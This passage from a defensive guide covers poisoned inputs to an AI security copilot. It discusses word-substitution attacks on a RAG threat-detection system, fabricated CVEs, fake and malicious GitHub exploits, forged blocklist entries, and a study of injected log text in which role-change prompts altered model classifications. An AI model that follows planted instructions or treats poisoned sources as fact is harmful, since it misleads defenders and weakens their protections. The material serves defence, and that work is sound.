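Another experiment separates the effect of wording from the effect of false facts. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, attacked a system that protects connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional classifier identifies the type of attack in the network traffic. The system then fetches a stored description of that attack and the details of the device, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking writes an analysis and recommends countermeasures.

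The researchers used a program to reword the stored descriptions, replacing individual words with near-synonyms until a smaller model, trained to recognise 18 kinds of attack from their descriptions, misclassified one kind as another. The description of port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine for services that accept connections, took five changes, such as replacing "port" with "interface". With the altered text, ChatGPT-5 Thinking still picked out the same abnormal traffic, but it tied the evidence less clearly to port scanning and left out a tool made for detecting it.

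The overall damage was small. On a ten-point scale, the researchers' average ratings fell from 9.73 to 8.69 on one dataset and from 9.67 to 8.43 on the other. Eight language models acting as judges recorded smaller falls. All these differences may be slightly too large, because the researchers graded their own attack and the published template for the judges puts the pre-attack answer first.

The prompt also included the traffic measurements and the correct name of the attack, which the classifier had already identified. The model could therefore work out most of the answer from evidence it could check, without the poisoned description. Ikbarieh and colleagues did not test descriptions containing false statements, and their attack required write access to the stored collection, which someone who writes a web page doesn't have. That person can, however, change a fact and keep the wording natural,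 which is harder to screen for.

### Checking a report before the copilot reads it

Screening should start by listing the claims in a report that would change what the team does. *KGV* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model for this step. Its instructions require at least three claims, which must cover the name of the event and who was behind it, the method of attack, and the time. That list leaves out software versions, the status of individual domains and the recommended response, which are good places for an attacker to put a false detail. A team that uses a model to extract claims should ask for these as well.

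A byline or logo doesn't prove who published a page, since anyone can copy it. The reviewer should find the report on the publisher's own site, at an address the team already has on file. The reviewer should also check the date, because an author can put any date on a page. For example, an article dated two years ago on a domain registered last month needs an explanation.

Ceraku built these checks into a system that verifies digital signatures where a document has them, tests whether the format and dates are valid, and scores the source's reputation. It rejects documents with low scores and labels those with middling ones. It also ranks documents by how far the rest of the collection supports them. When 90 of 300 documents were poisoned, an ordinary system typically gave the model three poisoned documents out of five, while the hardened system typically gave it two. The hardened system also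 answered fewer questions correctly, on both clean and poisoned collections, largely because it declined to answer or passed the question to an analyst when the evidence was weak. The experiment was small, simulated the analysts' feedback, and didn't separate the effect of the intake checks from that of the ranking. Even so, two poisoned documents in five is too many for a copilot that closes alerts by itself.

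If a report lists domains, addresses or file hashes, the reviewer can search the organisation's own logs for them. A match confirms that the indicator exists and that one of the organisation's machines encountered it, but not that the report is right about what it means. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because most organisations never encounter most attackers. Public reputation services often have no record of new indicators, so a check that treats unknown indicators as a sign of forgery will reject the reports the team needs most.

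Articles that agree may share one author. To check whether a claim has a second independent origin, the reviewer should follow the links and credits back to whoever examined the malware or the victim's machines, and count that person or company once.

Software that checks a report against other sources can easily mistake articles about a different flaw for corroboration. VeraCTI, a tool by Janku and colleagues, searches the web for articles related to a report and has a language model score each match out of ten. In their example, it assesses a real flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, and lists six corroborating sources. At least two of them concern a later flaw in the same product, and both score nine. VeraCTI correctly concluded that the report was genuine. But if somebody had changed the affected versions in the report, articles about a different flaw could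 not have exposed the change and would still have counted as support.

Detectors that examine the text itself look for traces of machine writing or patterns typical of known fakes, and they do well in their developers' own tests. *A Web Semantic Mining Method for Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence* (2024) reports an accuracy of 96.1% on a dataset its developers assembled. The detector that Pietrzak and colleagues trained was 98.5% accurate on its test set and 88.5% accurate on previously unseen data.

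The second figure is closer to what a team should expect, but even at that accuracy most warnings will be wrong when fakes are rare. Suppose a team loads 1,000 reports, ten of which are fake, and the detector is right 88.5% of the time on fake and genuine reports alike. It will catch about nine fakes and flag about 114 genuine reports, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong. Many of the flagged reports may also be true, since security companies can use language models to draft accurate reports. A warning is a reason to check a report sooner, but a pass should not make a team trust the report more.

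### Why one changed fact gets through

Tests of text detectors mostly use reports written entirely by a model, but an attacker can change one sentence in a true report. If that sentence has 20 words and the report has 2,000, an expert wrote the other 99% of the text. The style of the changed sentence does not reveal the error either, because a false version number looks like a true one. Only someone who knows or looks up which version had the flaw can spot GPT-2's mistake about the WordPress plugin.

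VeraCTI checks more than style, and its results show that the problem persists. For each report, it produces an estimate of how likely the report is to be false:

P(false) ≈ f(α·S + β·C + γ·I + δ·K)

S is the credibility of the source, C is how well outside articles corroborate the content, I is the data reputation services have on the indicators, and K is whether the report is internally consistent. The Greek letters are weights, and f turns the sum into a probability. In the current version the language model sets the weights implicitly, so a team can't inspect them.

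Janku and colleagues tested the tool on 150 reports in three equal groups. It achieved an overall F1 score of 0.88.

| Type of report | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic, from official advisories, vendors and intelligence platforms | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Written entirely by GPT-4 or Gemini Pro | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Authentic, with key details altered by hand | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

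The tool identified wholly invented reports most reliably, probably because other sources don't mention a made-up campaign. It mislabelled about two of the 50 invented reports and about 11 of the 50 altered ones. Janku and colleagues don't show how many of those 11 it labelled authentic and how many it labelled entirely invented. The difference matters because a team would reject a report labelled invented anyway. The researchers say the tool had most difficulty with altered reports that kept most of the original but changed a key technical detail or conclusion. These figures are approximate because each group had only 50 reports.

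Altered reports may be harder to screen because every term in the formula describes the report as a whole. If an attacker changes one claim out of ten, the other nine still match outside articles, the indicators still have a bad reputation, and the text is still coherent, so all four scores remain high. More corroboration of the same kind doesn't solve this, since it mostly supports the unchanged claims.

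Checking each claim separately avoids the averaging. Shafee and colleagues recommend a similar approach for long reports, with a separate assessment of each section and evidence for the parts that can be verified. *LRCTI* (2025) notes that most earlier work on the credibility of threat intelligence rates the source rather than the content, and proposes gathering evidence about the content in several steps. This takes time, so it makes sense to focus on the claims that would change a verdict or a response.

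VeraCTI mislabelled about six of the 50 authentic reports, often because they described new threats that few others had written about, or because they contained few indicators. A false report about a new threat has the same features, so while a threat is new, automatic scoring can do little more than flag reports for human review.

### One altered report, check by check

Suppose the browser extension on the accounts laptop steals session cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to a website. Anyone with a copy of the cookies may be able to use the account without the password. A security company publishes a report advising readers to remove the extension and end all the user's sessions. An attacker then publishes a copy of the report with one change, claiming that the extension only inserts advertisements and that removing it is enough. The copy still includes the extension's correct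 identifier and the domain it contacts, so the copilot finds the page when it searches for the domain.

If the attacker's page credits the company, the reviewer can compare it with the original on the company's site, find the altered passage, and keep the original for the team. But the attacker may have removed the credit and presented the work as his own on a site the team doesn't know, and the original may be available only to the company's customers. The publisher check then ends with an unknown author, which is a reason for caution but not proof of anything.

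The reviewer next picks out the claims that affect the response, namely that the extension only shows advertisements and that removing it is enough. The identifier matches the extension on the laptop, and the domain matches the logs. These matches would probably raise an automated score, but neither shows what the extension steals. Better evidence is in the extension's permissions, which show whether it can read cookies, and in the sign-in records for the user's accounts. A session that suddenly continues from an unfamiliar country would contradict the attacker's version, but clean records would not confirm it, because the intruder may not have used the cookies yet.

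A web search finds two more articles with the same reassuring description of the extension. Both link to the attacker's page, and neither author examined the extension, so the claim still has only one source. A text detector, if the team runs one, will probably flag nothing, because an expert at the security company wrote nearly every sentence.

The reviewer can keep the identifier and the domain as leads and mark the two claims about the extension as unverified, so that the copilot can't use those claims to decide the case. Meanwhile, an analyst can sign the user out everywhere and reset the password, which takes a few minutes. This is the right response if the claims are false and a minor nuisance if they are true.

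## Checking exploit code and vulnerability advisories

Suppose the browser on the accounts laptop is several versions out of date. The copilot needs to know whether an attacker could have used the unfamiliar domain to exploit a known flaw in the browser, so it looks for advisories and proofs of concept (PoCs). An advisory describes a vulnerability, the versions that have it and the fix. A PoC is code published to show that a vulnerability can be exploited, and investigators can use it to learn what an attack looks like in logs or network traffic. Many PoCs are on the code-hosting site GitHub, which doesn't vet them.

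A team can test a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit, which it can't do with most claims in a threat report, but a false PoC can mislead the testers. They may run it against a server, see it fail and conclude that the server is safe. An engineer may write a detection rule for the traffic it produces, although no real attack generates traffic like it. The code may also contain malware that infects the tester's machine. A copilot can spread the first two errors without running the code, by repeating the claims in a repository's description.

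### React2Shell

On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, published an advisory on a flaw that let anyone run commands on an affected server without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, has a severity score of 10 out of 10 and soon became known as React2Shell.

Baines works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and reviews public exploits by hand. His *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* reports that the first wave of exploits consisted almost entirely of useless AI-generated code. On the afternoon of 4 December a researcher published a PoC that worked, and others began to build on it. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 GitHub exploits and blocked 127. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counted about 145 PoCs and found that most did not trigger the flaw. The two companies probably applied different standards, since VulnCheck's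 approved set includes tools that only detect the flaw or leak data. On either count, about half or more of the PoCs were useless.

A failed test is weak evidence that a server is safe when many of the available exploits don't work. Suppose four teams each pick an exploit from a pool in which half work, and two of the teams have vulnerable servers. On average, one test on a vulnerable server succeeds and the other fails, and both tests on safe servers fail. One of the three failures therefore comes from a vulnerable server, so a failed test lowers a team's chance of having a vulnerable server only from 50% to 33%. Testing a second exploit may add little, because many of the repositories are copies.

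Trend Micro reported that real attacks began within 24 hours of the disclosure. It also warned of fake scanners that report a vulnerable server as safe, and of firewall rules that block a keyword found in many of the public exploits. The shortest working exploit doesn't contain that keyword, so such a rule would miss it.

Trend Micro's article mistakenly recommends upgrading to React 19.0.0 or later, although a search query further down lists 19.0.0 as vulnerable. A copilot that retrieved only the recommendation could tell a team running 19.0.0 that it had already fixed the problem.

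### What reviewers reject

The supply has since become worse. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups in 2026 by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. The company accepted about 51% of GitHub exploits over the previous couple of years, but about 45% in 2026. It reviews thousands a year, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall, though stricter reviewing could explain part of it. VulnCheck also sells the curated alternative, so it has a reason to stress how bad the public supply is.

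Reviewers most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit. It may be an empty placeholder, a summary, or a script that only checks whether a system has the flaw. The second most common reason is that the repository contains an AI-generated program that looks like an exploit but doesn't work. Reviewers also reject malware, deliberately unreadable code, copies of other repositories, and pages that ask for payment. The 55% rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how many claims are false, because a rejected repository can contain an accurate summary or a working checking script.

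Repositories without code may be a bigger problem for a copilot than for a person, because a retrieval system indexes the text even when a person would see that there is no code and leave. Peterson found that many of these descriptions restate the official advisory at greater length, so they match searches well and look like extra confirmation. They get few stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, but a search that ranks by similarity doesn't use stars. Peterson says that many commercial products import GitHub PoCs as a sign of risk without checking them.

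### Detection rules for attacks that don't exist

Detection engineers, who write the rules that make monitoring software raise alerts, often work from public proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs). h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) of GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attack traffic across the internet, give a hypothetical example in *The PoC Pollution Problem*. Five AI-generated exploits for one flaw all send requests to the same wrong address on the server, and an engineer who takes their agreement as confirmation writes a rule that misses the real attack. A copilot that compares sources could make the same mistake.

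They also describe two real cases, both involving Cisco products. In the first, PoCs on GitHub targeted a different address from the one in the original research, and VulnCheck's researchers helped determine which flaw was which. In the second, GreyNoise's data included a real request, apparently sent to exploit a flaw in Cisco's network software. Horizon3, the security company that had analysed the flaw, confirmed that the request could not work. It carried commands for the wrong kind of command line, and the file it tried to plant would never have reached the device.

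GreyNoise recommends starting from captured traffic instead of published code, but the second case reveals a limit to this advice. Captured traffic shows that somebody tried something, but people also send broken exploits. GreyNoise also recommends keeping a record of which sources publish working code, testing each exploit quickly against a vulnerable system, and never basing a rule on a single PoC. It treats an odd detail that appears in every available PoC as a warning sign. The article gives no count of rules spoiled in this way.

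### Malware aimed at the tester

*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025), a study from Leiden University, measured how often PoCs attack the person who runs them. The researchers searched GitHub for repositories that mention known vulnerabilities. They took a first snapshot in April 2022, reported their findings to GitHub that October, and took two more snapshots in 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant material, they had 20,423 repositories.

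Ordinary malware detection works badly here because even a genuine exploit behaves like malware. The researchers' tool, SecurePoC, instead looks for things a genuine exploit seldom needs. For example, a PoC's author can't know which system a stranger will test, so a fixed public internet address in the code is suspicious. The tool extracts such addresses, web links, ready-made programs and encoded text. It then checks the addresses, links and programs against VirusTotal and a database of abusive addresses, and leaves the decision to an analyst.

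To estimate the tool's accuracy, the researchers randomly sampled 367 flagged repositories, of which 312 contained programs or links. VirusTotal flagged something in 101 of these, but an experienced analyst confirmed malicious content in only 33. VirusTotal can raise false alarms over files such as security tools and compiled exploits. The researchers applied the share of 33 in 312 to all 4,839 repositories with programs or links and estimated that 508, or 2.5% of the collection, were malicious.

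Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.8% to 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate leaves out fixed addresses, encoded text and anything VirusTotal missed. The analyst also checked 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged and found no malicious ones. That result is still consistent with a rate of up to 3%, which would mean about 400 more malicious repositories among the nearly 14,000 unflagged.

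The security company Datadog then tried the tool on 49 malicious repositories from a single attacker, who hid malware in three ways. The tool produced a useful clue for each method. In one case, the attacker added the malware to genuine exploit code. Accounts in this campaign also promoted one another's repositories, so stars are poor evidence of quality. SecurePoC doesn't help with the other two harms, since an exploit that simply fails may contain nothing suspicious.

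### Carelessness and deception

Careless pollution is well documented and includes thousands of rejected repositories and about half of the early React2Shell exploits. Deliberate malware is also documented but much rarer. Peterson says malware doesn't make up a very large portion of what VulnCheck reviews, which fits the Leiden estimate.

There is much less evidence of people publishing fake exploits to make defenders misjudge a threat. Trend Micro lists false reassurance as a danger of fake scanners but doesn't say how many it found. Peterson mentions disinformation as one motive for AI-generated PoCs, alongside building a reputation, but doesn't document a case. The experiments by Park and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a deliberate fake would mislead an agent that had no competing evidence. A deceptive repository would also be hard to notice among so many careless ones.

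The same tests expose both, so a team doesn't need to establish the motive before rejecting a repository. If the code is malicious, the team should also check every machine that ran it, delete any copy from the retrieval corpus and report the repository to GitHub. GitHub removes almost everything VulnCheck reports, usually within a week.

### Who can write a vulnerability record

Identifiers such as CVE-2025-55182 come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the US non-profit MITRE runs with government sponsorship. According to NIST, the US standards agency, MITRE assigns identifiers together with authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software vendors. *Never Emitted* (2026) reports that the list of authorities had 543 entries in August 2026.

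*Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026) explains that the bodies that assign CVE identifiers check a report's formal consistency but don't reproduce the flaw. In 2018, a company filed 401 reports on blockchain programs, apparently using a script to find suspicious code. MITRE assigned about 500 identifiers that year for flaws of this kind. Anyone can request an identifier, and *Got a bogus CVE?*, a public collection of dubious records, notes that the requester doesn't have to contact the software's maintainers.

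The authority that issues a record also writes its description. jericho.blog's *Wait… We Needed That CNA Rule?!* (2026) reports that VulDB, one of the authorities, put one-line advertisements in its descriptions, although the program's rules forbid advertising. According to the rules, descriptions matter less than they used to because software reads the structured fields. A language model also reads the descriptions, so a compromised authority could use them to do more harm than an advertisement does.

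GitHub has its own advisory database. Maintainers can publish advisories for their own projects, any user can propose a correction, and GitHub's staff review some entries. Others arrive automatically from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with the label "unreviewed". According to a copy on cvelogic (2026), GitHub published one such entry about two hours after the NVD did, and the entry's description is only a notice that the issuing authority had withdrawn the record.

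NIST runs the NVD, where its staff add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Outsiders can't edit those details directly, but an error in the original CVE record carries over to the NVD.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability reports within days. Most were about SQLite, a small database engine that many other programs include. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* reports that the software company JFrog found that 54 were fabricated and the other described a real bug with false details. For several of the SQLite reports, JFrog's *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* explains that the cited code did not exist in the versions named or had nothing to do with the alleged flaw. The test inputs caused no crash, and SQLite's own advisory page did not list the flaws.

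Even so, the NVD marked the flaws as critical, and a team at the US cybersecurity agency CISA that adds data to CVE records agreed. The Linux company Red Hat scored one at 10, then lowered it to 7.6. A copilot that counted organisations would have found three apparent confirmations of one author's claim. Red Hat's *Bug 2507902* (2026) shows the extra work for one project, where staff opened a ticket for an invented flaw and closed it as "not a bug" less than five hours later. The Next Web points out that an AI coding agent might instead rewrite working code to fix such a flaw.

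SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE never contacted his team and that getting a record removed takes far more proof than getting one published. The false records were gone by 4 August. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, noted that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch in the same week that some of them appeared. Some projects have become numbering authorities to control their own records, but Hipp decided the process was too much work.

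This removal was quick, probably because so many companies use SQLite. Smaller projects may not even know that a record exists. A developer of the telephony software Kamailio wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) that his project had learned of several CVEs against it from the discussion there. VulDB rejected three disputed records against another program, dnsmasq, after a challenge. In the same archive, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba describes spending hours on a bogus claim whose identifier MITRE had reserved but not published. A search for the identifier returned only the claimant's LinkedIn profile, so the claimant was the only source of information about it.

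Some vulnerability records are marked "rejected" because an investigation found no security problem. But GCVE's *CVE-2026-25251* (2026) shows a record that MITRE rejected only because its source was under review, with a note that MITRE may publish it later. A copilot should give the reason for a rejection and never report "rejected" as "not vulnerable".

### Review and enrichment in late 2026

The NVD now provides a partial second opinion on fewer records than it used to. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, its staff have given priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, that affect federal systems, or that are in designated critical software (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). The rest appear in the database without immediate analysis.

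NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. A record's description and score may therefore come from the same person. NIST re-examines a changed record only if it learns that the change affects its earlier analysis. A corpus that imports records should store who wrote each field and flag any later change to the affected versions or severity.

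Publication dates are also unreliable. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that an old system is responsible and that MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. Until then, a copilot should not use the date in a MITRE record to judge whether a flaw is new or which of two claims came first.

CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data on 22 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the plan proposes metrics such as how often records need correction after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. The CVE program had already published more than 67,000 records that year. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 says many businesses still treat a record and the data added to it as one reliable source. He says that assumption "stopped being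 safe a while ago".

### Admitting a repository to the corpus

Few teams can test every exploit, so they should start with the products they run. They can also use reviewed collections, such as Exploit-DB or VulnCheck's free database. When taking code directly from GitHub, they should first reject repositories whose exploit code is missing or unreadable. A working checking script can stay if it is labeled as one. Even when the code is acceptable, the team should keep the repository's description out of the corpus until someone has checked it.

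The reviewer then compares the code with the advisory on the vendor's site. The code and the advisory should agree on the product, the affected versions, the component and the type of flaw. This comparison exposes many fakes without anyone running the code. Peterson describes a fake exploit for the encryption library libssh2 that sent its data unencrypted, although an attacker can reach the flaw only by using one particular cipher. Checking whether the function existed in the named version was enough to expose the invented SQLite flaws. In the first days there may be no detailed advisory, and the code should be treated as unverified until one appears.

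Next, the team runs the code on an isolated machine that holds no company passwords and connects only to the test target. The target should run a version known to be vulnerable, and a second target with the fix installed is useful for comparison. The tester should look for the effect on the target itself, such as a new file or a crash, because a fake exploit can print a success message. If the exploit works on the vulnerable version, the team can try it on an isolated copy of its own system.

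| Known-vulnerable target | Copy of the team's system | What the copilot may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The system is vulnerable |
| Works | Fails | This exploit failed on this set-up; another might work, so check the installed version against the vendor's advisory |
| Fails | Fails, or not tried | Nothing about the system; the exploit or the test is faulty |
| Not tried | Fails | Nothing reliable; test the exploit on a vulnerable target first |
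| Not tried | Not tried | The code is an unverified lead |

The team should store the test result with the exact version of the code, the software versions tested, the date and the tester's name. If the author later changes the repository, the new version needs its own test. A copilot may retrieve the note months later without its context, so the note should record the specific finding, such as "This exploit had no effect on version 4.2 on 9 December", rather than "we are not vulnerable", which may never have been true.

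## Taking in indicator feeds and free-text fields

The laptop's domain may also appear in an indicator feed. Feed entries are much shorter than advisories or threat reports, and often contain only a domain name, a date and a one-line comment. Feeds deliver thousands of entries, so usually nobody reads one before a copilot uses it.

### What one entry contains

Many feeds use Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format for describing threats. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about six million distinct STIX records from ten public sources and counted how often producers filled in each field. The table shows an invented entry for the laptop's domain beside the study's counts for 2.3 million indicators in STIX 2, the newer version.

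| Field | Invented entry | Share of indicators with the field filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern (the value to match) | domain name = payroll-sync.example | 100% |
| Valid from | 5 October 2026 | 100% |
| Valid until | (blank) | 1.4% |
| Created by | (blank) | 10.2% |
| Indicator type | malicious activity | 17.1% |
| Confidence | (blank) | Not among the fields in use |
| Name | Suspicious domain | Almost 100% |
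| Description | Contacted by a malicious browser extension | 92.7% |

The first six fields are structured, so software can check their format, compare them with other records and act on them. The name and description are free text, and a producer can write anything there. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) reports that thousands of organisations use MISP, an open-source sharing platform. MISP also has both structured fields and free text. A MISP event groups several indicators, each with a type, a value and a flag for automatic detection, and contributors can add comments, tags and a written report.

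A false value in an indicator feed makes a firewall block the wrong domain, whether or not the organisation uses a language model. A firewall ignores a false comment, but a copilot may read it and use it to explain an alert.

### Getting an innocent service listed

In October 2024, an attacker used forged network traffic to trigger automatic complaints against Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides where its users connect from. Every internet packet carries a source address, which the sender fills in and can falsify. A computer opens a connection by sending a short packet, and the target replies to the source address in that packet. The attacker sent these opening packets to many machines, with the addresses of Tor servers as the source. The replies went to Tor and no connection opened, but monitoring systems recorded the packets as scans and sent complaints to the companies hosting the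 Tor servers.

The complaints began on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). The attacker mostly imitated relays that only pass traffic within the network, and apparently wanted the relays' addresses blocklisted. GreyNoise and others helped trace the source, which went offline on 7 November. The attack took a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect Tor's users. But when the Tor Project published its account the next day, some operators still needed their hosting accounts back, and some providers were still blocking Tor addresses.

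The complaints also described more than their senders could have observed. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the notices accused relays of failed logins over SSH, a protocol for controlling a machine remotely. A login attempt needs an open connection, which an attacker using a forged address normally can't complete because the replies go to that address. If the attacker sent only opening packets, as the Tor Project describes, the software that wrote the notices had reported a single packet as an attempted break-in. CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions* reports that relay operators noticed the forgery when they saw stray replies to connections their machines had never opened.

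A copilot that looked up one of these addresses in a reputation service could have found reports from many places. Most would have been honest, since the reporters had received the packets, so counting reports would not have exposed the forgery. The Tor Project says one company produced much of the reporting and advises caution with its reports. It is more useful to check whether a report is based on a completed connection, which is much harder to forge than an opening packet.

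An attacker can also get a domain listed by sending security companies a program that contacts it. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security vendors harmless programs, some of which imitated software that records keystrokes. Vendors ran the programs on isolated machines, extracted the domains they contacted and passed these on. All nine of the researchers' domains ended up blocked or suspended. DNS services, which translate domain names into addresses, and public blocklists often acted within 24 hours. The registrar suspended six of the domains after 8 to 11 days.

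Another version of the test used the compression tool WinRAR inside a wrapper that malware authors also use. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The researchers used new domains with no history and did not try to get anyone else's domain listed. Vendors probably keep allowlists of well-known services, so the method should work best against small or recent domains, such as one that a payroll supplier registered last week.

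### Keeping a malicious domain off the list

An attacker whose domain is already listed wants it removed. Most feeds and blocklists accept removal requests to correct mistakes, so an attacker can clean up a site for a day and ask for a new review. In STIX, a producer can revoke an indicator, and the standard's suggested types include "benign", so an entry can also mark a domain as harmless. Jin and colleagues found that 2.7% of STIX 2 indicators used the revoked field. They also note that anyone can create or modify STIX data anonymously, and nothing guarantees that a producer's name is genuine.

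A copilot should treat an indicator's removal from a feed as a separate event with its own date and author. An analyst learns much more from "Feed A listed this domain on 5 October and removed it on 8 October, giving no reason" than from "not listed". If the importing software deletes withdrawn entries, the copilot can't report that the domain was ever under suspicion.

Attackers can also avoid getting listed. Some malware checks whether it is running on an analysis service and stops if it is, so the service never sees which domains it contacts. Galloway and colleagues searched 90 days of VirusTotal uploads and found 874 files containing all three of the internet addresses seen most often in their tests. Several malware families use nearly the same public list of such addresses. The researchers estimated that this evasion can reduce by 25% the number of vendors that receive the extracted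 indicators.

A domain may look clean even after vendors examine it. On average, about 27 engines on VirusTotal flagged the researchers' programs, but only about one flagged the domains those programs contacted. A low score for a new domain is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

### What measurements show about feeds

Jin and colleagues tested accuracy by looking up 672,985 shared indicators on VirusTotal. The share flagged by at least one engine was 97% for URLs, 78% for file hashes, 51% for IP addresses and 40% for domains. These figures measure error only indirectly, because an engine can miss a malicious domain, and an IP address that an attacker rented in 2020 may have had an innocent owner by the time the researchers checked. But they show that a feed's record with URLs is a poor guide to its record with domains.

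For web addresses, entries from a named producer appeared more accurate than anonymous ones (99.8% against 78%). Almost all the named entries came from PhishTank, a public database of fake login pages, so this comparison is weak evidence about named producers in general. VirusTotal has also used PhishTank as a source, which may have made the agreement partly circular.

Information attached to an indicator was often less reliable than the indicator itself. When the researchers compared STIX 2 entries with security companies' reports, the named attacker matched in 46% of cases and the named malware in 5%. Different names for the same malware probably explain some of the mismatches, and the malware figure is based on only 1,661 entries.

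Delay also varies by indicator type. Producers shared about 72% of web addresses on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. They were much slower to share file hashes. The first known sample of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, took 96 days to appear in one feed and 109 in another. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Of the 1,126 indicators it had in common with six public feeds over 31 days, it found 18.7% before the feeds did.

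To make up for gaps, defenders subscribe to several feeds, 7.7 on average according to a study cited in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023). These feeds overlap little. Only 4.1% of the STIX records that Jin and colleagues collected were duplicates across providers. Paid feeds also overlap little. *A different cup of TI* compared two leading vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, and found that their indicators overlapped by 2.5% to 4.0% on average. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

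Low overlap makes a second feed almost useless for checking the first. Suppose 90 of 100 entries in feed A are genuine, and feed B repeats 4% of the genuine ones and none of the false ones. On average, 96.4 of the 100 entries will be missing from feed B, and 86.4 of those will be genuine. An entry's absence from feed B therefore lowers the chance that it is genuine only from 90% to 89.6%. A match would be valuable if the two feeds were independent, but vendors often reshare one another's data, and the later discussion of antivirus verdicts shows how copying can look like agreement.

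This arithmetic is also a reason not to reject an entry just because no other feed has it. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) interprets the small overlap between paid feeds as a sign that they add little coverage. The small overlap could equally mean that each vendor sees attacks the other misses, in which case dropping one feed would lose most of what it found.

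### Comments that borrow a service's authority

Reputation services combine their own findings with text from outsiders. The table summarises how five common sources usually do this, and a team should confirm it against each service's current rules.

| Source | Who writes the text | What appears beside it |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Registered users, who can comment on a file, address or domain and vote it harmless or malicious | The number of security engines that flag it |
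| AbuseIPDB | Registered users, who report an address and can add a comment | An abuse score that the service calculates from the reports |
| AlienVault OTX | Registered users, who publish sets of indicators with a title, description and tags | The platform's name and the number of sets that mention the indicator |
| A MISP community | Users at member organisations; other members can propose changes | The community's name and any tags that it trusts |
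| WHOIS, the registration record of a domain or address | For a domain, the person who registers it, unless a privacy service hides the details | The registrar's name and the registration date |

Membership of a sharing community can be very broad. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, studied a volunteer coalition that shared indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic and had more than 4,000 members. Open communities are still worth using. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that public blocklists stopped more pandemic-themed phishing than existing defences did.

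The registry sets the registration date in a domain's WHOIS record, so a registrant can't backdate it. But the registrant can enter the name of a well-known payroll company as the owner, and registrars don't reliably check this. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students build language-model agents that query VirusTotal, WHOIS and PhishTank. It lists the registrant's contact information among the things that can help determine whether a domain is trustworthy, but an attacker who registers a domain supplies that information.

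When the copilot calls one of these services, the connecting software often copies the whole response into the prompt under a heading such as "VirusTotal result". VirusTotal's record for a domain can include WHOIS text alongside the engine counts, and AbuseIPDB can return reporters' comments with its score. The heading doesn't show the model which parts the company calculated and which parts outsiders wrote. If the copilot then cites VirusTotal as its source, the analyst can't see the difference either.

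There is little public evidence on how language models handle comments like these. The closest test appears to be *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which placed hostile text in log fields that outsiders control, such as web requests and attempted usernames. Direct orders to override the model's instructions did not work. Text that tried to give the model a different role was the most effective at changing how it classified an event. Summarising was much more vulnerable than classifying an event or recommending a fix. The experiments tested instructions injected into logs, so they don't show how often a false but ordinary-looking comment in a feed would succeed. They do suggest taking particular care with features that summarise community comments about a domain.

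### Handling an entry when it arrives

The importing software should first record where the entry came from, because the entry often doesn't show this. It should save the feed, the contributor's account if the platform reveals it, and what the contributor observed. It should also save three separate times: when somebody saw the activity, when the feed published the entry, and when the team imported it. The "created" date can't be used as the time somebody saw the activity. Jin and colleagues found STIX 2 records with creation dates earlier than the STIX 2 format itself, because producers had converted old records and kept the original dates.

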